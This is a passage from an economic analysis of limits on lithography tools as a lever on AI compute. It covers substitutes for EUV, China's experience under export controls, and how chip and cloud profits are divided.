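- If it does, and a TSMC wafer costs $10,000 to make, SMIC spends about $4,500 more for the same number of working chips. With 12 EUV layers avoided, that comes to about $375 per exposure.
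- If it doesn't, and TSMC's yield is 80%, SMIC needs four wafers at $14,500 each to match one of TSMC's. The extra cost is $48,000, or about $4,000 per exposure.

Both figures are well above the $95 that doubling the tool price would add, so a tax of that size wouldn't push advanced logic chips back to DUV. But they are well below the $14,000 that an exposure could be worth if a quota halved the number of tools. Even if each wafer cost $48,000 more, the 61,000 logic wafers needed for a one-gigawatt data centre would add only $2.9 billion, or about 6% of its price.

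Production capacity is a tighter constraint than cost. At a yield of 20%, a gigawatt would take about 244,000 logic wafers instead of 61,000, so chipmakers would need roughly four times the factory space, and a new factory takes two or three years to build. Replacing each EUV layer with three or four DUV exposures would also occupy another four or five DUV immersion tools per gigawatt. ASML makes about 130 of these tools a year, enough for well under 30 gigawatts even if nobody else bought any. No company has mass-produced 3 nm chips with DUV in place of EUV.

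Memory makers could go back to working without EUV much more easily. Micron made all its memory without EUV until 2025, including HBM for Nvidia's processors, and competed with two rivals that already used it, so the extra cost can't have been very large. Memory accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV exposures needed for a gigawatt of AI compute. If memory makers stopped using EUV and the freed capacity went to logic chips, the same EUV tools could support about 70% more AI compute. If memory makers halved their EUV use, the tools could support about 25% more.

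Shifting EUV tools from memory makers to TSMC would also take time and money. Micron's first process with EUV gets about 30% more bits from a wafer than the one before, so going back to the older process would require more wafers and factory space to make the same number of bits. Tools already in memory factories would help TSMC only if their owners sold them and ASML spent months moving them. It would be simpler for memory makers to give up their places in the queue for new tools, but that would work only while ASML is still allowed to sell new tools.

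The choice between EUV and DUV was once close for logic chips as well. Patel and Koch recall that EUV tools at first produced too little light to compete on cost with DUV quadruple patterning at 7 nm. EUV tools have since become faster and chip patterns finer, so replacing EUV is harder than it was in 2018.

### Older 7 nm factories

Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the podcast on which Dylan Patel gave most of these figures, asked why the industry couldn't make AI chips in its older 7 nm factories. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion calculations a second in a common 16-bit number format. The B100, two generations later, performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could repeat at 7 nm. The host assumed the world has about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm, roughly 150,000 wafers a month, and suggested that the 7 nm capacity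 might yield another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

Patel replied that the comparison understates the gap. Nvidia now designs its chips for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a 16-bit test misses much of the improvement. More importantly, large models run across many chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, served one of its models on 160 processors. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, around one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Older chips hold fewer transistors, so the same model has to be spread over more chips and loses more time moving data between them.

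As evidence, Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper chips when each user receives 100 tokens a second. Blackwell's raw calculating power is only two or three times Hopper's. But TSMC makes both generations on nearly the same process, so finer lithography explains very little of the 20-fold gap. Most of it must come from networking, packaging and design, and a new 7 nm chip could use some of those improvements. Patel partly accepts this, but says that certain features can't be moved to an older process and that chipmakers can use any packaging improvement on 3 nm chips too.

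Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which is how much work a 7 nm wafer with a modern design can do relative to a 3 nm wafer. At 150,000 wafers a month, the older factories make 1.8 million a year. If each wafer did a third of the work of a 3 nm wafer, a year's output could supply the logic for the equivalent of 11 gigawatts of current chips, or about 3 gigawatts if each did a tenth. However, those factories already make other products, and the new chips would still need memory and would use more electricity for the same work. Designing a chip and bringing it into production would take about two years.

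Patel thinks the industry might do this if compute became valuable enough. A levy of a few hundred million dollars on EUV tools wouldn't make it worthwhile.

### xLight and Substrate

Two American start-ups are working on light sources that could change how many ASML tools the industry needs. One of them, xLight, is developing a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that produces EUV light. It would stand outside the factory and supply up to 20 EUV tools, replacing the tin source in each. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, expect a moderate improvement, because the speed of the tools' moving parts and the heating of their mirrors would soon limit further gains. ASML's own 1,000-watt source will face the same limits, so the gains from the two sources would largely overlap.

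Substrate wants to replace EUV tools. It has built a machine that prints with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and says it can make advanced wafers for half the present cost. Patel, Koch and colleagues modelled a 5 nm process under favourable assumptions and found a saving of 25%. They estimate that the machine costs around $40 million, a tenth of the price of a High-NA tool. If this holds up in production, restricting ASML alone could not limit chipmaking for long.

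Substrate is still far from production. As of October 2025, it had shown good test patterns, but it aligned successive layers to within 1.6 nanometres, compared with about 0.9 for ASML's latest EUV tools. Patel, Koch and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought volume production could begin at the end of the decade "in the absolute best-case scenario". SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, although it says the staff who did this analysis had no access to confidential information. Substrate plans to use the machines in its own factories, so TSMC couldn't buy them to get around a quota.

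### Better algorithms and slower models

Better algorithms can also partly make up for missing tools. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines the cost of running models and finds that, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency was improving about threefold a year, which is a similar rate. The trend is uncertain enough that Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list changes in the compute that leading AI systems require as an open research question.

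If efficiency keeps improving at this rate, the gains will outweigh those from any of the hardware substitutes within a year or two. But most of this progress would happen without a restriction, and only the extra progress caused by scarce compute counts as substitution. If a quota led AI companies to work harder on efficiency, and the halving time fell from eight months to seven, they would gain an extra 16% a year. In less than two years, that would offset the 23% lower ceiling the industry would face in 2030 if tool shipments halved.

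Scarce compute could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In another 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that remains true, AI companies that can't scale up will gain less from new algorithms. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

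Companies can also get more from a chip by running models more slowly. Patel thinks Anthropic could run its Opus 4.6 model at about half the speed and charge a quarter or a fifth of the price, because each chip would serve many more requests at once. Anthropic doesn't offer this because customers prefer the faster version. Customers might choose differently if a quota made compute much more expensive, especially for work that can wait overnight.

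Chipmakers would gain less by replacing HBM with ordinary memory, even though ordinary memory gives about four times as many bits per wafer. HBM delivers around 2.5 terabytes a second along one stretch of a chip's edge, while ordinary memory in the same space delivers at most about 0.13, so the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data.

### What a levy would trigger, and what only a quota would

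The table compares the substitutes. The gains are rough estimates, some overlap, and most assume that the number of EUV tools stays at its end-of-2026 level.

| Substitute | Possible gain | Extra cost | Delay | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity from phones and PCs | AI output could double, but the ceiling stays the same | Dearer phones and computers | Months | Already happening; a quota would speed it up |
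| Faster sources on installed tools | 25% to 50%, if upgrades are possible | Unknown | About 2030 | Would happen anyway |
| Pattern shaping | About 12% | None; it saves money | Several years | Already happening; a levy would extend it slightly |
| High-NA tools | Work of up to 2.4 standard tools on a few layers | About twice the price per tool | 2028 for memory, 2030 at TSMC | A flat levy; a quota could block it |
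| DUV for memory | 25% to 70% | Probably modest | Two to three years | Partly a levy, mostly a quota |
| DUV for advanced logic | Well under 30 gigawatts from a year's DUV immersion tools | $375 to $4,000 per exposure avoided | Two to three years or more | Only a quota |
| Older 7 nm factories | 3 to 11 gigawatts a year | More electricity and new designs | About two years | Only a quota |
| Substrate's X-ray tools | Unknown | Possibly cheaper than EUV | 2029 or later | Under way; a quota would raise the reward |
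| Better algorithms | An extra 16% a year if halving takes seven months | More research | Gradual | Mostly happens anyway |
| Slower models | Four or five times the output on work that can wait | Longer waits | Immediate | Only very dear compute |

A levy that doubled the price of tools would mainly affect choices between options that already cost about the same. Memory makers might keep a few more layers on DUV, and chipmakers might use pattern shaping more widely. If these changes reduced the number of tools needed per unit of compute by 5% to 15% over several years, the elasticity of substitution would be about 0.1 to 0.2.

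Under a hard limit, chipmakers would also move memory and some advanced logic back to DUV and use the older factories. By about 2030, these measures and wider use of pattern shaping might let the same EUV tools support 1.5 to 2.4 times as much compute. If this happened once the cost of an exposure had risen about 20-fold, to $2,000, the elasticity would be 0.15 to 0.3. It would be much closer to zero in the first year or two, because nobody can build factories or redesign chips that quickly.

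Halving the number of tools would reduce compute by 8%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, a tool cost share of 0.4% and a demand elasticity of 1.5. The earlier figure of 22% used a cost share of 2.4%. The reduction would be 25% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, and 3% with 0.3. Hicks's formula assumes smooth substitution, but real chipmakers would run short of factory space and DUV tools, so the true loss could be larger.

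Chipmakers' flexibility comes mostly from multi-patterning, which depends on DUV immersion tools. A quota on both DUV immersion and EUV tools would leave them with pattern shaping, upgrades and the DUV immersion tools they already own. If such a quota lowered the elasticity to 0.05, halving the number of tools would cut compute by 38%.

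## Stockpiling and the record of the restrictions on China

The restrictions on China are the closest thing to a real test of a tool quota. Chinese chipmakers have faced a quota of zero on EUV tools since 2019 and a partial limit on DUV immersion tools since 2023. They have made AI chips anyway, partly with machines and components they bought before each rule took effect. The United States also restricted AI chips, memory and other factory equipment in the same years, so separating the effect of the tool limits from the effects of these other restrictions takes some work.

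### The sequence of restrictions

In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV tool to China. Despite American suspicions, nobody has shown that one has arrived since.

DUV tools remained freely available for much longer.

| Date | New restriction | What Chinese chipmakers could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks EUV exports | Every DUV tool |
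| October 2022 | The United States restricts AI chips, American chipmaking equipment and the work of American staff | Every DUV tool from ASML and Nikon |
| January 2023 | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reach an informal understanding on lithography | The same, as no new rule was yet in force |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, require licences for advanced DUV immersion tools | Older immersion models such as ASML's 1980i |
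| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licensing to the 1970i and 1980i | Those models, with a licence |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and software that adapts DUV tools to multi-patterning | Immersion tools with a licence, and simpler DUV tools |

The MATCH Act would turn the partial limit on DUV immersion tools into something close to a ban, but Congress has not passed it.

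SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, before any government had restricted ASML's DUV tools. It could order the machines like any other customer, so it didn't need a stockpile to make its first 7 nm chips. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV tools that chipmakers stockpiled before the restrictions. That is probably right for the volumes SMIC reached later.

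### Why a limit on sales starts with a rush of orders

A lithography tool works for ten years or more, so a chipmaker that expects a ban can buy several years' worth of tools now. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts the price of one of ASML's DUV immersion tools at nearly $90 million. At 10% interest, buying it two years early costs about $19 million extra, or a fifth of its price. A chipmaker will gladly pay that if it would otherwise have to leave part of a new factory empty.

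A ban on new sales also does not affect machines that are already installed. If a chipmaker that planned to buy ten tools a year buys thirty before the ban takes effect, its output stays on course for three years. The first visible effect of the ban is therefore a rise in sales.

Chinese chipmakers had plenty of warning that restrictions were coming. The Dutch rule of September 2023 had only two months' formal notice, but the American rules of October 2022 and the three-country understanding of January 2023 had already signalled it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) counts a window of about two years before the Netherlands also restricted the older immersion models.

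Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's DUV immersion sales in 2024, AEI reports, citing the think tank CNAS. ASML sold 129 of these tools that year, so about 90 went to China. AEI values them at $5 billion to $7 billion, out of the nearly $12 billion that ASML earned from China. At TrendForce's higher price, the 90 machines would have cost about $8 billion, still less than ASML's total from China.

The size of the whole Chinese fleet is less certain. AEI says only "several hundred", while @lithos_graphein puts it at 350 immersion tools in operation but gives no source. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If the figures of 350 and 180 are both right, nearly half the fleet arrived before 2021 or after 2024. This is possible because Samsung and SK Hynix have run large memory factories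 in China for many years, but the two sources may also be counting different things.

Besides buying tools before the restrictions took effect, Chinese chipmakers found ways around them. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The United States had blacklisted one building for its work on advanced chips, but the other could import equipment freely because it claimed to make only older ones. A buyer could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and decide later which factory to put them in. Patel and his co-authors estimated that a network of chip factories tied to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. A quota that counted every tool would prevent this kind of evasion,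 because it wouldn't depend on who the buyer was or what they promised to make.

China could buy so much partly because other customers were buying less. The same SemiAnalysis article shows that toolmakers' revenue stayed near its record during a downturn in the chip industry, mainly because of sales to China.

China's share of ASML's system sales has since fallen from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Most of that fall comes from growth in sales elsewhere. ASML expected revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and a fifth of that is about $10 billion, a little less than the nearly $12 billion in sales to China in 2024.

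Another rush may be under way. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) puts China's share at about 16% for the first half of 2026. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that in October ASML still expected 20% for the whole year, so the share in the second half would have to be well above 20%. Chinese chipmakers may be buying ahead of the MATCH Act, though ASML's chief executive gave the simpler reason that China keeps building new factories.

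### Hoards of dies and memory

Huawei also stockpiled parts for AI chips. An AI chip package contains one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, next to stacks of HBM. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around American controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, Huawei got 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. If 70% of the dies worked, Huawei had 2.8 million, enough for 1.4 million chips at two dies per chip.

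Chinese firms then stockpiled memory. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last few months of 2024, just before the American restrictions on HBM took effect. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks, so this was enough for up to 1.6 million of them.

Stockpiled chip parts go out of date faster than chipmaking tools do. Each stockpiled memory stack holds 16 gigabytes, but Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs faster stacks that hold at least 24. Huawei therefore has to use the old memory to make more of its older 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles of dies and memory to run out in 2026.

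### How a stockpile of tools decays

Tools last longer than stockpiled parts, but only if they are maintained. AEI says DUV immersion tools need specialised work about every six months, often done by ASML engineers in China. Without those engineers, the machines would drift out of adjustment, and each repair would use up spare parts that the factory couldn't replace.

Estimates of how long this would take range from six months to a year and a half. Patel and colleagues gave the lowest in 2024, writing that Chinese factories would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable" within six months of losing foreign sales and service. Their estimate covered all chipmaking equipment, including American etching and deposition machines. Nobody has tested any of these estimates, and Chinese factories have been preparing. Tom's Hardware reports that they already keep older ASML machines running with independent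 engineers and grey-market parts.

A chipmaker with many tools can also strip some for parts to repair others. If it gave up a fifth of its working tools each year, a fleet of 350 would shrink to 280 after one year, 224 after two and 179 after three.

This might hardly affect AI chips, because making them takes a tiny part of the fleet. AEI says that Huawei wanted 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies at Huawei's current die size, so even if only 20% worked, Huawei would need about 57,000 wafers. At 100 exposures per wafer, that is 5.7 million exposures. AEI puts the theoretical maximum for one DUV immersion tool at 2.4 million exposures a year, so five tools running at half that speed could do the work.

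The number of DUV immersion tools therefore probably does not limit China's output of AI chips today, and a ban on selling more would probably not limit it soon. Poor maintenance could still reduce that output long before China ran out of machines. Multi-patterning needs very precise alignment, so a tool that has lost its fine adjustment may still be good enough for car chips but not for AI chips.

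### What China has made without EUV

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much slower. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its calculating speed), and Nvidia's comes to 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarises the same research, describes this as a roughly 25-fold gap. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, that gap amounts to a delay of about three and a half years.

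AEI gives a lower figure, 1% to 2% of the capacity of the "US-led chip ecosystem". It takes this from an article in *Time* and doesn't explain how it was measured. The two estimates are not far apart, because Nvidia accounts for only part of the American side, which also includes Google's and Amazon's chips, while Huawei accounts for most but not all of China's.

Much of Huawei's output still depends on the hoards. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips of 2026 by the memory they use:

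| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Hoarded and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

About two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year therefore comes from chips that use hoarded or smuggled memory. Without those chips, Huawei's output would be about 2% of Nvidia's.

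The same dependence affects the best-known comparison of Chinese and American data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there. They concluded that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together provide as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

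Cottier and Bye put Horinger at between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still well below what Colossus 2 has now.

A comparison of single sites is a poor measure of total computing power, since a country can spread its chips over many buildings. Horinger is also poor evidence of what SMIC can make without EUV. Nearly all of its chips are 910Cs, and someone who took a 910C apart found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside, so the site shows what Huawei could do with its stockpiles. The first clear evidence of what SMIC can make without EUV should come in 2027. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects that its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through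 2028.

### China's own lithography tools

Chinese chipmakers would be less exposed to foreign limits if they could buy lithography tools at home. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making DUV immersion tools. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to the version published by The Straits Times. SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first ones during 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that all five had already been delivered. Either way, the factories are still testing the tools and not yet using them for volume production.

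Aishengna's output of five machines this year is very small compared with ASML's, which is about 130 a year. Even at 20 a year, Aishengna would need more than 17 years to replace a fleet of 350, and its machines are probably slower. Tom's Hardware compares the design with an ASML model from 2008. It also reports that Aishengna imports many critical components from Japan and that supply delays are limiting this year's production. A new export rule could cut off those parts too.

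China's work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. A prototype finished in early 2025 produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production tools. The government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Forecasts of when China will catch up differ by a decade or more. The most detailed one comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and uses two simple methods. The first takes the time the world's chip industry needed to get from early development to commercial production and adds it to the date when China started. EUV took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020. China would therefore finish in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

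The second method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and assumes that China will progress from there at the pace ASML did. The AI Futures Project judged that China's DUV immersion prototype of 2025 was about as good as ASML's tools of 2007. ASML took another 8 years to sell a tool capable of 7 nm production, and TSMC took 11 to begin such production, so China would reach the same points in 2033 and 2036. If the Chinese tool is instead as good as the model that ASML first shipped in 2009, by the AI Futures Project's dating, the estimates become 2031 and 2034.

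| Forecast | DUV immersion tools | EUV tools |
|---|---|---|
| The bank UBS, September 2026, reported by TrendForce | High-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese-made by 2030 | Working but not yet commercial by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 7 nm production in 2032 to 2038 | Commercial 5 nm production in 2037 to 2044 |
| @lithos_graphein, November 2026 | Not by 2030 for the models under export controls | No date |

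The forecasts are about different events, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. A company can produce DUV immersion tools in volume well before any chipmaker uses them for 7 nm chips at a profit. ASML had EUV tools that could have been called "pre-commercial" from 2006 until 2019. UBS also compares China's present skills with ASML's in about 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV tools. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce them in about 2041, in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.

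China could well develop lithography tools faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approach worked, some of them used to work at ASML, and they can take apart the machines China has already imported. AI systems can help with software and simulation, and they have improved a great deal since the forecast. But Chinese suppliers of optics and photoresist are far less experienced than Zeiss and the Japanese suppliers, and until recently Chinese chipmakers avoided domestic lithography tools whenever they could buy from ASML.

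That reluctance may matter less now. Since the end of 2025 the government has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms. Those firms supplied 35% of all equipment bought in 2025 but only 18% of lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. The export restrictions presumably helped bring about this rule, though Beijing had already wanted self-sufficiency in chips for many years.

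On this evidence, Chinese EUV tools are unlikely to make many chips before the mid-2030s. Chinese DUV immersion tools could become useful around 2030, though by then they would mostly add to a fleet that is already large enough to make China's AI chips.

### How much of the gap comes from tools

A 25-fold gap is between four and five doublings. Lithography tools probably explain one or two of them.

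Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip does about 6.6 times as much work. The difference in numbers comes mainly from Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI considers the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026. China's memory makers started late with HBM, lack some of the foreign equipment for stacking it, and have only begun to expand production. The American ban on HBM sales then cut Huawei off from the three companies that make nearly all of it. The ban on EUV tools can't be the main cause of the shortage, since Micron has made HBM for Nvidia without EUV.

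Tools have a clearer effect on the work each chip does. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. This difference explains at most a factor of two in performance per chip, since many of Nvidia's 2026 chips still use an older, less dense process. Huawei also uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, half the size of Nvidia's, probably because larger dies made with multi-patterning too often contain a defect. If so, lithography explains part of another factor of two. The rest of the gap comes from chip design, power supply and the number formats that each chip handles well.

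SMIC was behind TSMC before it lost access to EUV. It began making 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC began using a comparable process. Patel and colleagues put the gap at about five years in 2024, so the EUV ban had added little by then. The ban should add more from now on. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade. TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020, so SMIC would then be about ten years behind. But new processes no longer increase density as fast as they once did, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead in density to remain at about two to one.

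These shares could change if China solved its memory problem. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers alone can provide in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Tools, along with Nvidia's better designs and packaging, would then explain more of the gap.

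The computing power available to China's AI companies depends more on American restrictions on selling finished chips than on what China makes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the purchase would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year.

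The restrictions on tools and on chips depend on each other. If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, a limit on tools would take some business from SMIC but hardly reduce the computing power available in China. The ban on chips would also be much easier for China to withstand if SMIC had EUV tools.

Weak software also holds back the chips that Huawei does make, a problem that EUV tools would not have fixed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

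### Why a worldwide quota could work differently

The restrictions on China have probably had little effect on the world's total supply of AI chips. In 2023 the finance chief of Applied Materials told investors that if the company couldn't ship a tool to China, "it would be shipped somewhere else in the world for production". Lam Research, another American toolmaker, lost its largest customer because of the 2022 rules, but its sales recovered within about a year. A worldwide quota would prevent toolmakers from making up lost sales by selling to other customers.

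China has also been able to import chips. Huawei relied largely on dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in 2025, and Chinese AI companies have used Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled. Under a worldwide quota there would be nowhere to import extra chips from, so in this respect China's record understates the effect of such a quota.

In another respect, the Chinese case overstates the effect of a quota. China had no EUV tools when the ban on sales began, so its chipmakers were left with none. The rest of the world will have about 340 by the end of 2026. A quota on new tools would leave all of these in use, and TSMC could keep making 3 nm and 2 nm chips. It would run short of capacity for these chips but wouldn't have to return to an older process, as it would in SMIC's position.

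Chipmakers outside China might also respond differently to scarcity. SMIC has kept making AI chips despite low yields because the Chinese government wants the chips and subsidises the factories. TSMC would accept such yields only if its customers paid enough, which they might do under a strict quota.

Buying ahead should be harder under a worldwide quota than it was for China. In 2023 and 2024 ASML had tools to spare because other chipmakers had cut their orders, whereas its EUV tools are now nearly sold out through 2027. If governments announced in 2027 that a quota would begin in 2029, chipmakers could buy only as many tools as ASML managed to build before then. ASML already plans to raise its output to 110 tools in 2028. But the announcement would give it a reason to build more than that before the quota began, and a long notice period would give it time to do so.

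AI companies could hoard processors and memory instead, as Huawei did, but that would cost them more than hoarding tools because chips become outdated quickly. If new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, a processor stored for two years does about half as much computing as a new one for the same electricity.

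## Who would pay the tax or keep the scarcity profits

A quota on lithography tools would create scarcity profits, because the price would rise until buyers wanted no more tools than the law allows. One objection to restricting the tools is that it would mainly enrich the companies that sell them or already own them. The profits wouldn't undo the cut in compute, but they would affect which companies support the restriction, which fight it, and who can afford to look for ways around it.

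### Where the money for one gigawatt goes

A gigawatt of AI compute costs roughly $50 billion. About $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia, according to the figure Jensen Huang gave investors in August 2025. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) was about 75% at the end of that year. At that margin, Nvidia keeps about $26 billion and pays the other $9 billion to TSMC, the memory makers and its other suppliers.

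TSMC's gross margin at the time was about 62%. If a wafer costs $10,000 to make, as in the earlier example, TSMC charges about $26,000 for it and receives $1.6 billion for the 61,000 logic wafers needed for a gigawatt. SK Hynix reported an operating profit of 58% of its sales, after paying for research and overheads.

ASML receives far less, about $120 million per gigawatt when the price of its EUV tools is spread over ten years of output. Its gross margin was 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

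Further down the supply chain, AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies, and Patel discussed rents of $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. A cloud company that spends $1.40 an hour to own and run an H100 and rents it out for $2 has a margin of 30%. Patel also estimated that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts, at $40 billion a year in rent, to add $60 billion of annual revenue. Each gigawatt would then bring in about $15 billion a year and leave Anthropic about $5 billion after rent.

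| Company | Sales per gigawatt | Gross margin | Gross profit per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, EUV tools only | $0.12 billion | 57.5% | $0.07 billion |
| TSMC | $1.6 billion | 62% | $1 billion |
| Nvidia | $35 billion | 75% | $26 billion |
| Cloud company | $10 to $13 billion a year | 30% | $3 to $4 billion a year |
| AI company | $15 billion a year | 33% | $5 billion a year |

Nvidia makes nearly 400 times as much gross profit on a gigawatt of AI computing power as ASML does on the EUV tools used to make the chips. ASML also earns money from DUV tools and servicing, and both companies have to pay for research out of gross profit. Even so, if the price of EUV tools doubled, the extra cost with financing would be about $195 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of Nvidia's gross profit.

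ASML is very profitable. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports third-quarter net income of €4.96 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). About €0.5 billion of the latest profit came from a rise in the value of ASML's stake in an AI company, according to *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (中财网, 2026), a digest of brokers' notes. Without that gain, net profit would have been 38% of sales.

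### Who earns scarcity rent now

A high margin isn't necessarily scarcity rent. Nvidia's gross margin was already about 75% in 2024, and much of it presumably comes from having better chips and software than its rivals. Scarcity rent is easier to see when the price of an unchanged product rises.

Memory is the clearest case. By Patel's figures, its price rose from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12. If the cost of making it hardly changed, at least $8 of that $12, or two-thirds, is extra profit. Some of that profit makes up for memory makers' losses in the last slump.

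Cloud companies with spare chips are also earning scarcity profits. Patel calculates that if Nvidia could make as many new chips as customers wanted, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. But some AI companies have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour. That is $1.40 above the 2026 figure, or about $12,000 a year for one chip.

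Most cloud companies can't charge that much for most of their chips, because they rented them out years in advance. Over 98% of CoreWeave's computing power is on contracts longer than three years. The customers keep the scarcity profits, since they pay the old price for chips that have become more valuable. Patel thinks OpenAI gained this way by signing five-year contracts early, while Anthropic committed to less and had to buy more at the last minute.

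Something similar happens at TSMC, which had not raised its prices when Patel spoke in March. Its capacity is worth more than customers pay for it, so a place in the queue is valuable. Nvidia secured its place by making non-cancellable orders before Google and Amazon did, and the podcast's host recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have over 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. TSMC also considers more than price when it allocates capacity. Patel says it prefers to supply makers of ordinary server processors, whose sales grow more steadily.

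A moderate tax would come out of these profits, because taxing a sold-out tool leaves the number of tools unchanged. TSMC would pay the tax and try to recover the money from Nvidia. Nvidia could easily afford it but would struggle to pass the cost on to AI companies, which already pay about as much as they are willing to.

### Why ASML charges less than it could

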